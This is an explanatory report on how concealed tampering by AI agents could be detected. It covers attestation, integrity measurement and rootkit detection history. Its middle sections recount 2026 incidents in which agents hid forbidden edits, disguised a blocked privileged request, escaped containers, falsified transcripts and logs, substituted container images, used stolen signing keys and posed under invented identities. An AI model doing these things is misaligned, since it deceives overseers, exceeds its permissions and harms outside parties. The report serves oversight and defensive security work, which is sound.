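# Detecting concealed tampering by AI agents with attestation and integrity measurement

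## What would it mean for an AI agent to change a computer and hide the change?

An AI agent is an AI model that operates a computer by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next command, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Companies use agents for programming and system administration, and some of that work needs root access, which is full administrative control of an operating system. An agent with root access can change almost any software, setting or record on the machine. It can also change the software people use to inspect the machine so that the first change no longer shows, and the two changes together are concealed tampering.

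For decades, computer security has dealt with human intruders who change a computer and hide the change. These intruders used rootkits, software that maintains an intruder's access to a system and hides its own presence. Defenders developed integrity measurement, which computes a cryptographic fingerprint of software or system state and compares it with an expected value. They also developed attestation, in which a machine sends signed evidence of its measurements to an outside party, often with the help of a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

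In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) observes that current AI systems are still bad at concealment and that in recent incidents they left plenty of evidence in logs and in their written reasoning. He argues that such records help only while the agent cannot subvert them, so engineers should treat the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as security-critical.

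### The layers of a computer

To reach the disk or the network, a running program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like system goes through one call, named "read". When an administrator types a command to list the files in a folder, the command prints whatever the kernel returns.

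A container is a program or group of programs to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Engineers package it as an image, which holds the executables and libraries the application needs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that the host machine's kernel supplies everything else, so twenty containers on one server normally share one kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and behaves like a complete computer. The software beneath it, called a hypervisor, divides the physical processor and memory among several virtual machines. *gVisor Isolation*, a page from the container-management project Kubernetes, describes a hybrid in which a second kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts a container's system calls before they reach the host.

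The firmware runs directly on the hardware, below the hypervisor (or below the kernel, on a machine without a hypervisor). It starts when the power comes on and loads the rest of the software.

Each layer depends on what the layer beneath it supplies. For example, a monitoring program that checks whether someone has altered a file reads that file through the kernel. If the kernel returns the old contents instead of the new ones, the program will run its check correctly but on the wrong data. A better program would not help, because it would read through the same kernel. The dependence runs one way, so whoever controls a lower layer can inspect and alter the layers above it and determine what they receive.

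In *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (1997), Arbaugh and Farber described how higher layers of a computer system treat the integrity of lower layers as an axiom. They wrote that if the hardware is valid, a layer's integrity can be guaranteed if and only if the layers below it are checked and control passes upward only after those checks are complete. The argument is by induction. Valid hardware checks the firmware before starting it, sound firmware checks the next stage, and so on. Skipping one check breaks the guarantee for everything above that point. Arbaugh and Farber noted that real systems typically did not meet these conditions.

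Security engineers call the parts on which everything else depends in this way the trusted computing base. *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. "Trusted" here means only that security fails if the part fails. For a monitoring program on an ordinary server, the trusted computing base includes the kernel, any hypervisor, the firmware and the processor, which amounts to many millions of lines of code. At the bottom is a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because nothing beneath it checks it.

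### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one letter or a whole disk. In its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), NIST specifies this family of functions and calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that fits a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash, and because any change to a message will almost certainly change its hash. A defender can therefore store a 32-byte hash for each approved program and recompute it later to check whether even one bit of the program has changed. This security depends on what attackers can compute, so a function can become insecure over time. In 1995 NIST described an older function, SHA-1, as secure in almost the same words, and in 2017 researchers from CWI Amsterdam and Google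 published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A more common weakness is that anyone who can rewrite both a program and the list of expected hashes can make them match.

A digital signature protects the list. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a document, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature belongs to that document. If someone alters the document after signing, its hash changes and the check fails. A computer can also use signatures to check its own layers as it starts. *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* (Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype in which each layer checks a signature on the next before passing control to it. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly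 these bytes. It doesn't show that the bytes are harmless or true, and an agent that can use the key can produce valid signatures too.

### The parts of an agent deployment

The model in an AI agent only takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The transcript is the record of this process, including the commands, their results and sometimes the model's reasoning.

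Bolin remarks that the main output of such an agent is often what it has changed on the machine, rather than its final message. The message "I added the file" is a claim about the machine, and it may be false.

Besides the model and harness, an agent system includes a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, usually a container or a virtual machine. The host is the computer that runs the sandbox. In larger deployments, an orchestration service starts, stops and replaces sandboxes across many hosts, and a log store keeps the transcripts. The number of these parts that the agent can reach varies a great deal.

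| Part | What it does | Agent on a user's own machine | Hosted agent with separated parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next command | Usually on the provider's servers | On the provider's servers |
| Harness | Runs commands, returns results | Where the agent acts | Outside the sandbox |
| Sandbox | Confines the commands | Where the agent acts; may cover only some tools | Where the agent acts |
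| Host | Supplies the kernel or hypervisor under the sandbox | The same machine | Directly beneath the agent |
| Orchestration service | Starts and replaces sandboxes | Usually absent | Elsewhere |
| Log store | Keeps the transcript | Often the same machine | Elsewhere |

Codex, as Bolin describes it, is a local agent. Its harness runs on the user's computer, and its sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, and OpenAI keeps no copy for customers who have opted out of data retention, so their only full transcript may be on the machine where the agent works.

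Anthropic's hosted service began with a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness, the sandbox and the session log at first shared a single container. Engineers found failures there hard to diagnose, and code written by the model ran next to the credentials for other services. They later moved the harness out, put the credentials in a vault that the sandbox cannot reach, and made the session an append-only log outside both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says the log holds every model call, tool call and result, so a whole run can be reconstructed. But even a perfect log will record a false result if something inside the sandbox falsifies the text that the harness gets back from a command.

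The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same separation when it tests for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a harness, Inspect, that sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. Its later Engineering Playbook adds another place to keep records, a layer between researchers and the companies that supply the models, where AISI can audit calls.

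Popular open-source agents often separate their components much less. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants of the kind OpenClaw made popular. They write that in many such systems, the tools, the memory, the file access and the component that calls the model all run in one trust domain, so no boundary protects any of them from the others. They found system logging partly implemented in one of the four agents and missing from the other three. Their generic description of these agents also counts log files as temporary data, which the software can delete when a task ends.

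### One test server, three changes

Suppose a company gives an agent root access to a test server and asks it to make a failing set of tests pass. While working, the agent replaces a monitoring program on disk with a version that always reports normal operation, alters the running kernel so that a certain file no longer appears in folder listings, and deletes the log entries that recorded what it did. It does not matter here whether the agent had a hidden purpose or the monitor was simply in the way of the task.

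The three changes leave different traces. The replaced program is a file whose hash no longer matches the approved one. Anyone who reads the disk through an unaltered kernel can detect the mismatch in seconds.

The altered kernel is harder to detect. The agent changed only the copy in memory, so the copy on disk is still the approved one and its hash still matches. The hidden file also remains on disk, but the kernel's reply to a request is now false. Every program on the server depends on such replies, including any program that checks the monitor, so the change to the kernel can corrupt the evidence of the change to the monitor.

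If an agent deletes log entries, the data that remains may all be correct. There is no approved version of the log to compare it with, because nobody knows in advance what a server will do on a given day. Detecting the deletion requires a copy the agent couldn't reach, or a log designed to make missing entries detectable.

An agent that only leaves something out of its final message has made none of these three changes, so an administrator who doubts the message can check the server and find out what is missing. If the agent has made all three, checking the server is no longer enough to tell whether the message is accurate.

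### How far the agent's access reaches

An agent confined to a container can alter the files and logs inside it, but not the kernel, which belongs to the host. It can tamper with the monitor and the log only if they are in the same container. If the sandbox is a virtual machine and the agent has root access inside, it can also alter that machine's kernel, though not the hypervisor. Operators normally replace a container with a fresh one from the image instead of repairing it. This removes any tampering, but also the evidence unless someone saves a copy first. Agents may also find and exploit flaws in their sandboxes to escape them, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark to test this.

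On the test server, the agent has root access on the host. It can make all three changes and access everything in the containers on that host. If the host is a virtual machine, the agent still cannot reach the hypervisor. It also cannot reach records on other computers, unless the server holds credentials that allow them to be deleted.

An agent that controls the systems that build or approve software has a different kind of power. Chandramouli and colleagues describe the usual route. Automated tools assemble an image, people and programs test it, the organisation signs it and sends it to a registry, and an orchestrator fetches it and runs it on many machines. An agent that can alter software at the start of this route doesn't need to break into any server. The false monitor arrives through the normal channel with a valid signature, and its hash goes on the list of approved values, so every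 later comparison succeeds. Agents that write and merge code may come close to this position without having root access on a production machine.

### What counts as detection

To detect a hidden change, an observer outside the agent's control must compare evidence the agent cannot forge with a reference the observer knows to be correct. A monitor running under a kernel the agent has altered is not outside the agent's control. A file listing from that kernel can be forged, even if a person reads it on another computer. A list of approved hashes that the agent has edited is no longer a correct reference.

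*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, sets out standard engineering terms for these roles. An attester produces evidence about its own state. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce, and passes its result to a relying party, which decides what to do, such as admitting the machine to a network or taking it out of service. A machine's evidence about itself could be false, so the scheme has each layer measure the next one up. A layer then does not normally make claims about itself, and a designer has to ensure that it cannot alter the claims the layer below has made about it. The document describes machines as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'" and leaves the people who run the system to decide what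 the reference values should be.

Whether an observer is outside an agent's control depends on the agent's access. A monitor on the host is independent of an agent locked in a container, but an agent with root access on the host can rewrite it. Observers outside the host are safer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems when agents under test took unsanctioned action in July 2026. Observers within an agent's reach are vulnerable. OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal monitoring and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Transcripts also need care, since the agent wrote part of them. Rein advises treating an agent's reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, however securely they are stored.

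A failed comparison shows that something has changed, but not who changed it or why. An administrator who installs an update and forgets to register the new hash will set off the same alarm as the agent that replaced the monitor.

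## Have AI agents concealed what they changed?

AI agents have concealed what they changed in a small number of documented cases, all from 2026. In most of them, an agent broke a rule to finish a task and then tried to hide this. Agents being tested at OpenAI in July acted most like a rootkit, because they made the software that ran their commands return false results.

### Cover-ups in everyday work

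The earliest of these accounts is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's staff had used early versions since February. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, these versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. An automated review of transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found clear cover-ups less than once per million transcripts. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version, though it warns that the rate could be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option. These figures include only cover-ups that a reviewer or monitor recognised.

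In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change. It then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's history in Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their files. Anyone relying on that history would have missed the edits, although the files would still have differed from an older copy kept elsewhere. In another case, a safeguard in Claude Code stopped the model from starting a process with extra privileges. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. The safeguard blocked the second attempt too.

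Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity during two cover-ups. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, and used an activation verbaliser, which turns internal activity into short English descriptions.

In one of the two transcripts, the model wrote a workaround for missing file permissions and designed it to disable itself after running. The model added a comment to the code saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active as it wrote the code, and the verbaliser described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". A person reading the transcript might have accepted the explanation in the comment.

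In the other transcript, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer came up in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the leak was accidental. The model then submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak and widened the margin of error so that the answer would not look suspiciously exact. By then, features related to avoiding suspicion were active.

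Anthropic concludes that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning left this unclear. That is plausible, but the link between a feature and behaviour isn't simple. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with unsafe code, the model often refused to continue instead of behaving worse. Both transcripts came from sessions already known to contain a cover-up. They are evidence that these tools can help explain a cover-up, but not that the tools would find one among millions of ordinary sessions.

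Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal of its own. In an experiment that bears on where the behaviour came from, researchers cut transcripts off just before the model misbehaved and had two versions of the model continue them, one from before the later stages of training and one from after. The later version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but deceived or concealed slightly less often.

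Anthropic had not anticipated the risk when it first gave staff the early versions. The serious incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated behaviour tests imitated poorly. It eventually counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, most of which involved reckless actions but no cover-up.

### Agents that falsified their own transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it had trained to be highly persistent, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks out of 898 that no model has solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways around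 them and discovered that they shared a software repository, which they turned into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Nearly all of this material dated from 7 to 13 July. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication,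 but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The agents had a reason to alter their transcripts. They had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI had not in fact set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

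At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified command results. The agents had broken out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machines, where they could interfere with the software that ran their commands. On 9 July, they could add false text to a real result. By the morning of 11 July, they could make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The harness recorded these false results as it received them. Anthropic's hosted service has the same weakness, as noted earlier.

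All the falsified results that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the steps needed to set them up were visible earlier in the same transcript. They found no case in which an agent had falsified a long series of results to achieve some further aim. At least a dozen agents helped develop the techniques, and nearly a hundred reproduced them. Some agents apparently crashed their own machines or lost the ability to run commands while doing so.

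An agent whose transcript already showed that it had seen the flag needed to change that old entry, because falsifying a new result would not help. Many agents edited or deleted log files inside their containers, though they usually acknowledged in their reasoning that the scorer probably used a different copy. They were right, and the edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read. Some agents also tried to make their containers reset, which would have erased recent activity from the transcript. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful rewriting of past entries by 13 July. They are a little less certain about resets, since a successful one would have removed some of the evidence that an agent had caused it. But the agents discussed their attempts at length on the message board and kept reporting failure.

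### How much the investigators could have missed

Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out subtle falsification, which would be designed to be hard to find. Their automated search missed several falsifications that they later found by other means, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably somewhat above 7%. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To measure the gap, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

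The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one instance, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have.

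They counter that the crude tests they saw were far from a falsification that removes all evidence of itself. If agents had progressed from one to the other, some intermediate attempts should have turned up in the transcripts. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied, though it depends on the assumption that agents would have improved in visible stages. It provides little evidence about the following week, when agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems.

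### Did the falsification reach OpenAI's logs?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool an evaluator. It also says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

This is hard to reconcile with the other investigation, in which Wijk and colleagues found false command results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. They guess that if OpenAI had used a scorer that checked how agents obtained their flags, it would have read transcripts like these. If OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts, some of what the monitors saw was false.

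Both accounts could be accurate under at least two explanations. OpenAI's graders and monitors might use a separate record, made at a point the agents could not reach. Or OpenAI might regard a log as unaffected if nobody changes it after the harness writes it, even if the result it stores was already false. Neither document has enough detail to show whether either explanation is correct. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

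The ExploitGym grader is a simpler case. It did not read transcripts, so a false command result in one could not have misled it. For a monitor that does read transcripts, the difference between the two explanations matters, because a separate record could reveal the falsification but an unaltered copy of a false result could not.

### Root access on the machines underneath

OpenAI reports that some agents gained control of machines outside their own sandboxes. An agent first obtained root access on the virtual machine around its container on 9 July. On 19 July, agents obtained root access on a worker node, a machine that runs containers for many different jobs. From there they moved into connected systems and became administrators of the whole cluster. OpenAI's account of this access does not describe agents hiding changes on the node, but an agent with root access could in principle alter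 the kernel that all of the node's containers depend on.

Also from 9 July, an agent tampered with the store of container images in the shared repository. It made the repository save an image the agent controlled under the name of a trusted one. Any job that later requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any job had fetched or run the false image. Systems that verify images check a hash or a signature because an image's name doesn't establish what it contains.

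A further incident on 19 July left even fewer traces. Agents based on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen, and the code to use it. They created new administrator credentials, which the repository accepted as valid. OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to leave their own software on the repository. Comparing the repository's programs with approved hashes would not reveal this kind of access, because valid credentials do not change any program.

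### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual requests associated with the repository's accounts, and the alert led OpenAI to the agents. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service.

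OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, it received an alert about agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the repository had failed under heavy use, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and unauthorised plug-ins. They took the repository offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version, but agents were exchanging messages through the new one by 8 July. In these episodes, OpenAI's staff found clear evidence of what the agents were doing but underestimated it, which was a bigger problem than concealment.

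When OpenAI did respond in full, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. It reimaged the worker nodes it knew were compromised, replacing their software with a clean copy, and began rebuilding the entire cluster, along with its database and storage. Rebuilding has an advantage over repair when an intruder has had root access, because nobody has to find every hidden change first. But it works only if the clean copies are sound and the agents haven't altered anything beneath the software being replaced.

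OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident includes tighter network restrictions, virtual machines around high-risk code, sensors on host machines and automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These measures would mainly help OpenAI contain agents and notice suspicious behaviour. The published plan doesn't mention attestation, measured boot or any other method for proving afterwards that a machine is still running the approved software, though OpenAI may use such protections without having said so publicly. The plan also doesn't explain how the new sensors would stay reliable if an agent gained root access on the same host.

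### Hiding things from people

The agents in the OpenAI incident were mostly concerned with automated checks. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering a transcript always aimed to trick the scorer. Reasoning about avoiding detection by people was rare and weak. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious code bland descriptions such as "isolated diagnostics".

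Later the same month, AISI found more deliberate behaviour in 122 runs of a single hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, this one altered a record to mislead someone who had become suspicious.

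AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent realised it was acting in the real world, or how far it took the exercise for fiction. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, much as the unsolvable tasks in ExploitGym did. The prompt can't fully explain why agents broke the limits, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

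AISI's security team learned of the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, from an alert triggered by the agent sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

### What gave the agents away

Much of the evidence came from places the agents did not control. AISI noticed network traffic leaving its systems, OpenAI noticed unusual account activity, and the open-source maintainer distrusted the code, so none of them needed accurate reports from a machine that an agent had altered.

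The other main source was the agents' own reasoning, where they were often remarkably open. Agents at OpenAI wrote out their plans to falsify transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they wanted to manipulate the reasoning itself, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators don't know why. They suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Monitors benefit from this openness, but it may not last. In the Mythos Preview case, the model's tidy explanation for disabling its own workaround had already made the written record harder to interpret.

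The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some regarded reporting as outside their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

These cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds, because they were all discovered. They are consistent with Rein's view that current agents are bad at hiding what they do, but a large group of agents can improve quickly. The agents at OpenAI went from adding a line of false text to replacing whole commands in less than two days. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied stop on 13 July, six days before agents obtained root access on a worker node, so they contain no evidence of how well an agent with that access could hide a change.

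## How did rootkits hide, and how were they caught from inside the system?

Human intruders with root access have used rootkits to hide their activity for more than thirty years. *SeqShield* (Ghodeshwar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rootkit" to Unix-like systems of the early 1990s, although *A Study of Rootkit Stealth Techniques and Associated Detection Methods* (Nerenberg, 2007) dates the first rootkits to the 1980s. An intruder needs root access before installing a rootkit, because the rootkit itself does not break into the computer.

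As defenders learned to check one layer of the computer, intruders moved their rootkits to the layer below and falsified the results it returned.

### Replaced programs and file checkers

Early rootkits replaced the programs an administrator would use to look for an intruder. Linux Pro Magazine's *Kernel 2.6 rootkits and the quest for Linux security* mentions doctored versions of ps, which lists running processes, and netstat, which lists network connections. The kernel still gave these programs correct data, but they left the intruder's entries out of their output.

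Tripwire, a free program from Purdue University, was an early response. Kim and Spafford wrote it after repeated break-ins across the internet, because administrators had trouble finding all the backdoors that intruders left (*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, 1993). An administrator first runs Tripwire on a clean machine, where it records a fingerprint of each chosen file's contents along with details such as owner and size. On later runs it computes the fingerprints again and reports any added, deleted or changed files. Older checkers relied on details such as a file's length and modification time, which an intruder with root access could preserve while changing the contents.

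Kim and Spafford tested several kinds of fingerprint on 254,686 files from seven computers. A 16-bit checksum produced tens of thousands of coincidental matches between different files, but the 128-bit functions produced none. They also looked at deliberate forgery. One workstation could find a match for the login program's 16-bit fingerprint in under half a second, but 130 workstations found no match for a 128-bit fingerprint in several weeks.

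Kim and Spafford recommended keeping the fingerprint database on read-only media or a tightly controlled server so that intruders couldn't edit it. They also made Tripwire self-contained, because a checker that calls other programs on the machine could receive false results from one that an intruder had altered.

By late 1993, Kim and Spafford estimated that several thousand sites were using Tripwire. Users reported that it had detected several intruders, but also colleagues making unannounced changes and at least one failing disk. Files changed for so many unforeseen reasons that administrators updated Tripwire's database regularly. They could mistakenly approve a tampered file in any update, and Kim and Spafford warned against automating the process too much.

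The file checker Tripwire and package managers that verify installed files made replaced programs easy to detect, according to Linux Magazine's *Fourth-Generation Rootkits*.

### False answers from the kernel

Intruders responded by altering the kernel itself, so that every program received false answers, including file checkers such as Tripwire.

Davis (2009) writes in *Rootkit Detection* that most kernel rootkits should be able to defeat any detector that runs as an ordinary program. If the detector scans memory, the rootkit can notice the scan and supply fake memory. Moving the detector into the kernel lets it read more of the system directly, but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rootkit has the same privileges and can alter the detector or the data it reads.

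In practice, few rootkits went that far. Davis explains that code to deceive detectors was much harder to write than the rootkit itself, so many rootkit writers did not bother. He judged that defenders were winning at the time, but that depended on how much effort human programmers were willing to spend. AI agents that can write and test code with little human effort may weaken the defenders' advantage.

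Davis also describes the paradox that every rootkit has to stay hidden, but the computer has to run it. Some part of the system must therefore keep enough accurate information to find and run the rootkit, and a detector can look for that information.

Antivirus companies at first relied on signatures, which are patterns of bytes taken from known malware. Signatures work well against rootkits that analysts have already obtained, but not against privately written ones. No signature would exist for hiding code that an agent wrote itself. Signatures can also miss known rootkits that have been slightly changed. The security company Elastic submitted ten Linux rootkits to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. On average, about 30 of 66 engines recognised the originals. After a trivial edit that didn't affect what the rootkits did, the average fell to about 18.

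### Comparing two views

Cross-view comparison looks for the hiding itself by obtaining the same information in two ways and checking for differences. One way should bypass the part of the system that returns false results.

Suppose the file missing from folder listings on the test server described earlier is called helper.bin. An administrator asks the running system for a list of files, then makes a second list by reading the disk's index directly, without using the kernel's normal listing function. Any file that appears only in the second list deserves attention. For a stronger check, the administrator shuts the server down, starts it from a separate clean disk and makes a third list.

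| File | Normal listing | Disk index, read from the running system | Listing after a clean boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | Present | Present | Present |
| helper.bin | Missing | Present | Present |
| shutdown.log | Missing | Missing | Present |

Comparing the first two lists is enough to expose helper.bin. If the agent had also falsified direct reads of the disk, helper.bin would be missing from both, and only the clean boot would reveal it. The file shutdown.log is a false alarm, because the server created it while shutting down, after the first two lists were complete.

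The cross-view comparison does not detect that the agent replaced the monitor, because the false monitor is not hidden and appears in every list. Detecting the replacement requires comparing the monitor's fingerprint with an earlier one, as Tripwire does. *Detecting Stealth Software with Strider GhostBuster* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2005) calls this a "cross-time" comparison. It finds more kinds of tampering than a cross-view comparison but raises more false alarms, because legitimate software often changes files and rarely hides them.

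Wang and colleagues built GhostBuster at Microsoft Research and tested it on 12 Windows programs, including rootkits, a commercial keylogger and four commercial products for hiding files. Ten of the programs hid files, six hid the settings that made them start automatically, four hid running processes and one hid a code library loaded into other programs. GhostBuster found the hidden items in every case, although one program required an advanced mode.

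The scans were fast enough for regular use. On seven of eight test machines, checking for hidden files took between 30 seconds and 7 minutes. The eighth, which held 95 gigabytes of data, took 38 minutes. Checking the automatic-start settings took about a minute at most, and checking processes and loaded code took up to 5 seconds. Starting from a clean CD added 1.5 to 3 minutes.

The file scans on running systems produced no false alarms, and the clean-boot comparison produced two or fewer on every machine but one. That machine had seven, and disabling a management service reduced them to two. In smaller tests on Linux and FreeBSD, the method found hidden files with at most four false alarms.

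GhostBuster did well against programs whose developers had not planned for it, but these results don't show how it would perform against a rootkit designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a program with enough privilege can always try to interfere with the lower-level scan, so they call the resulting list a "truth approximation".

To catch a rootkit that hides from every program except GhostBuster, the researchers ran GhostBuster's code inside all the other programs. In one demonstration, an antivirus scanner had the signature for the rootkit Hacker Defender, but the rootkit hid its files from the scanner. When GhostBuster's code ran inside the scanner, the comparison revealed the hidden files. If the rootkit had left its files visible to the scanner, the signature would have caught them.

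Cross-view tools quickly became popular. In June 2005, *Thoughts about Cross-View based Rootkit Detection* (Rutkowska, 2005) observed that many people had started to see the method as the ultimate way to detect all rootkits. Its examples of recent tools included RootkitRevealer, which later that year played a part in the best-known rootkit case.

The music company Sony BMG had released CDs with copy-protection software called Extended Copy Protection. According to Ghodeshwar and colleagues, the software secretly installed itself on customers' computers, restricted what customers could do, and compromised their privacy and security. Mark Russinovich, a Windows expert and co-author of RootkitRevealer, discovered it in October 2005 when he tested a new version of the tool on one of his own machines. RootkitRevealer could detect that something was hiding files, but it couldn't identify Sony BMG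 as the source, so Russinovich had to work that out himself.

The method is still in use. *Linux Rootkit Detection*, a 2026 talk, presents a small tool that can compare five ways of listing processes, fifteen ways of searching for them by brute force and three ways of listing files. Using many ways makes it more likely that a rootkit fails to hide from one of them, but they all depend on the running kernel.

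### Changes to kernel code and kernel data

Detectors can also examine the kernel directly. Much of its code should not change while the computer runs, so a detector can compare the code in memory with the original file on disk. Davis describes tools that do this for individual functions. On the test server, this check could find the altered kernel even though the copy on disk was clean, if the detector received the real contents of memory.

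Other changes leave the code intact. The rootkit FU hid a process by changing data. When a program requests the running processes, the Windows kernel reads them from a list. FU removed the process from that list, so the kernel read the list correctly but returned an incomplete result. The process kept running because the kernel uses separate records to decide what to run next. A hash of the kernel's code would have matched the approved value throughout. GhostBuster needed its advanced mode to find the process, which it did by checking another of the kernel's records.

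Ramaswamy (2008), in *Detecting kernel rootkits*, describes Rutkowska's classification, which separates malware that modifies parts of the system meant to stay constant from malware that modifies parts meant to change. Only the constant parts have a known correct value, because processes start and stop all the time and drivers legitimately alter some of the data that tells the kernel which code to run. An unusual value might come from a rootkit or from a new network driver.

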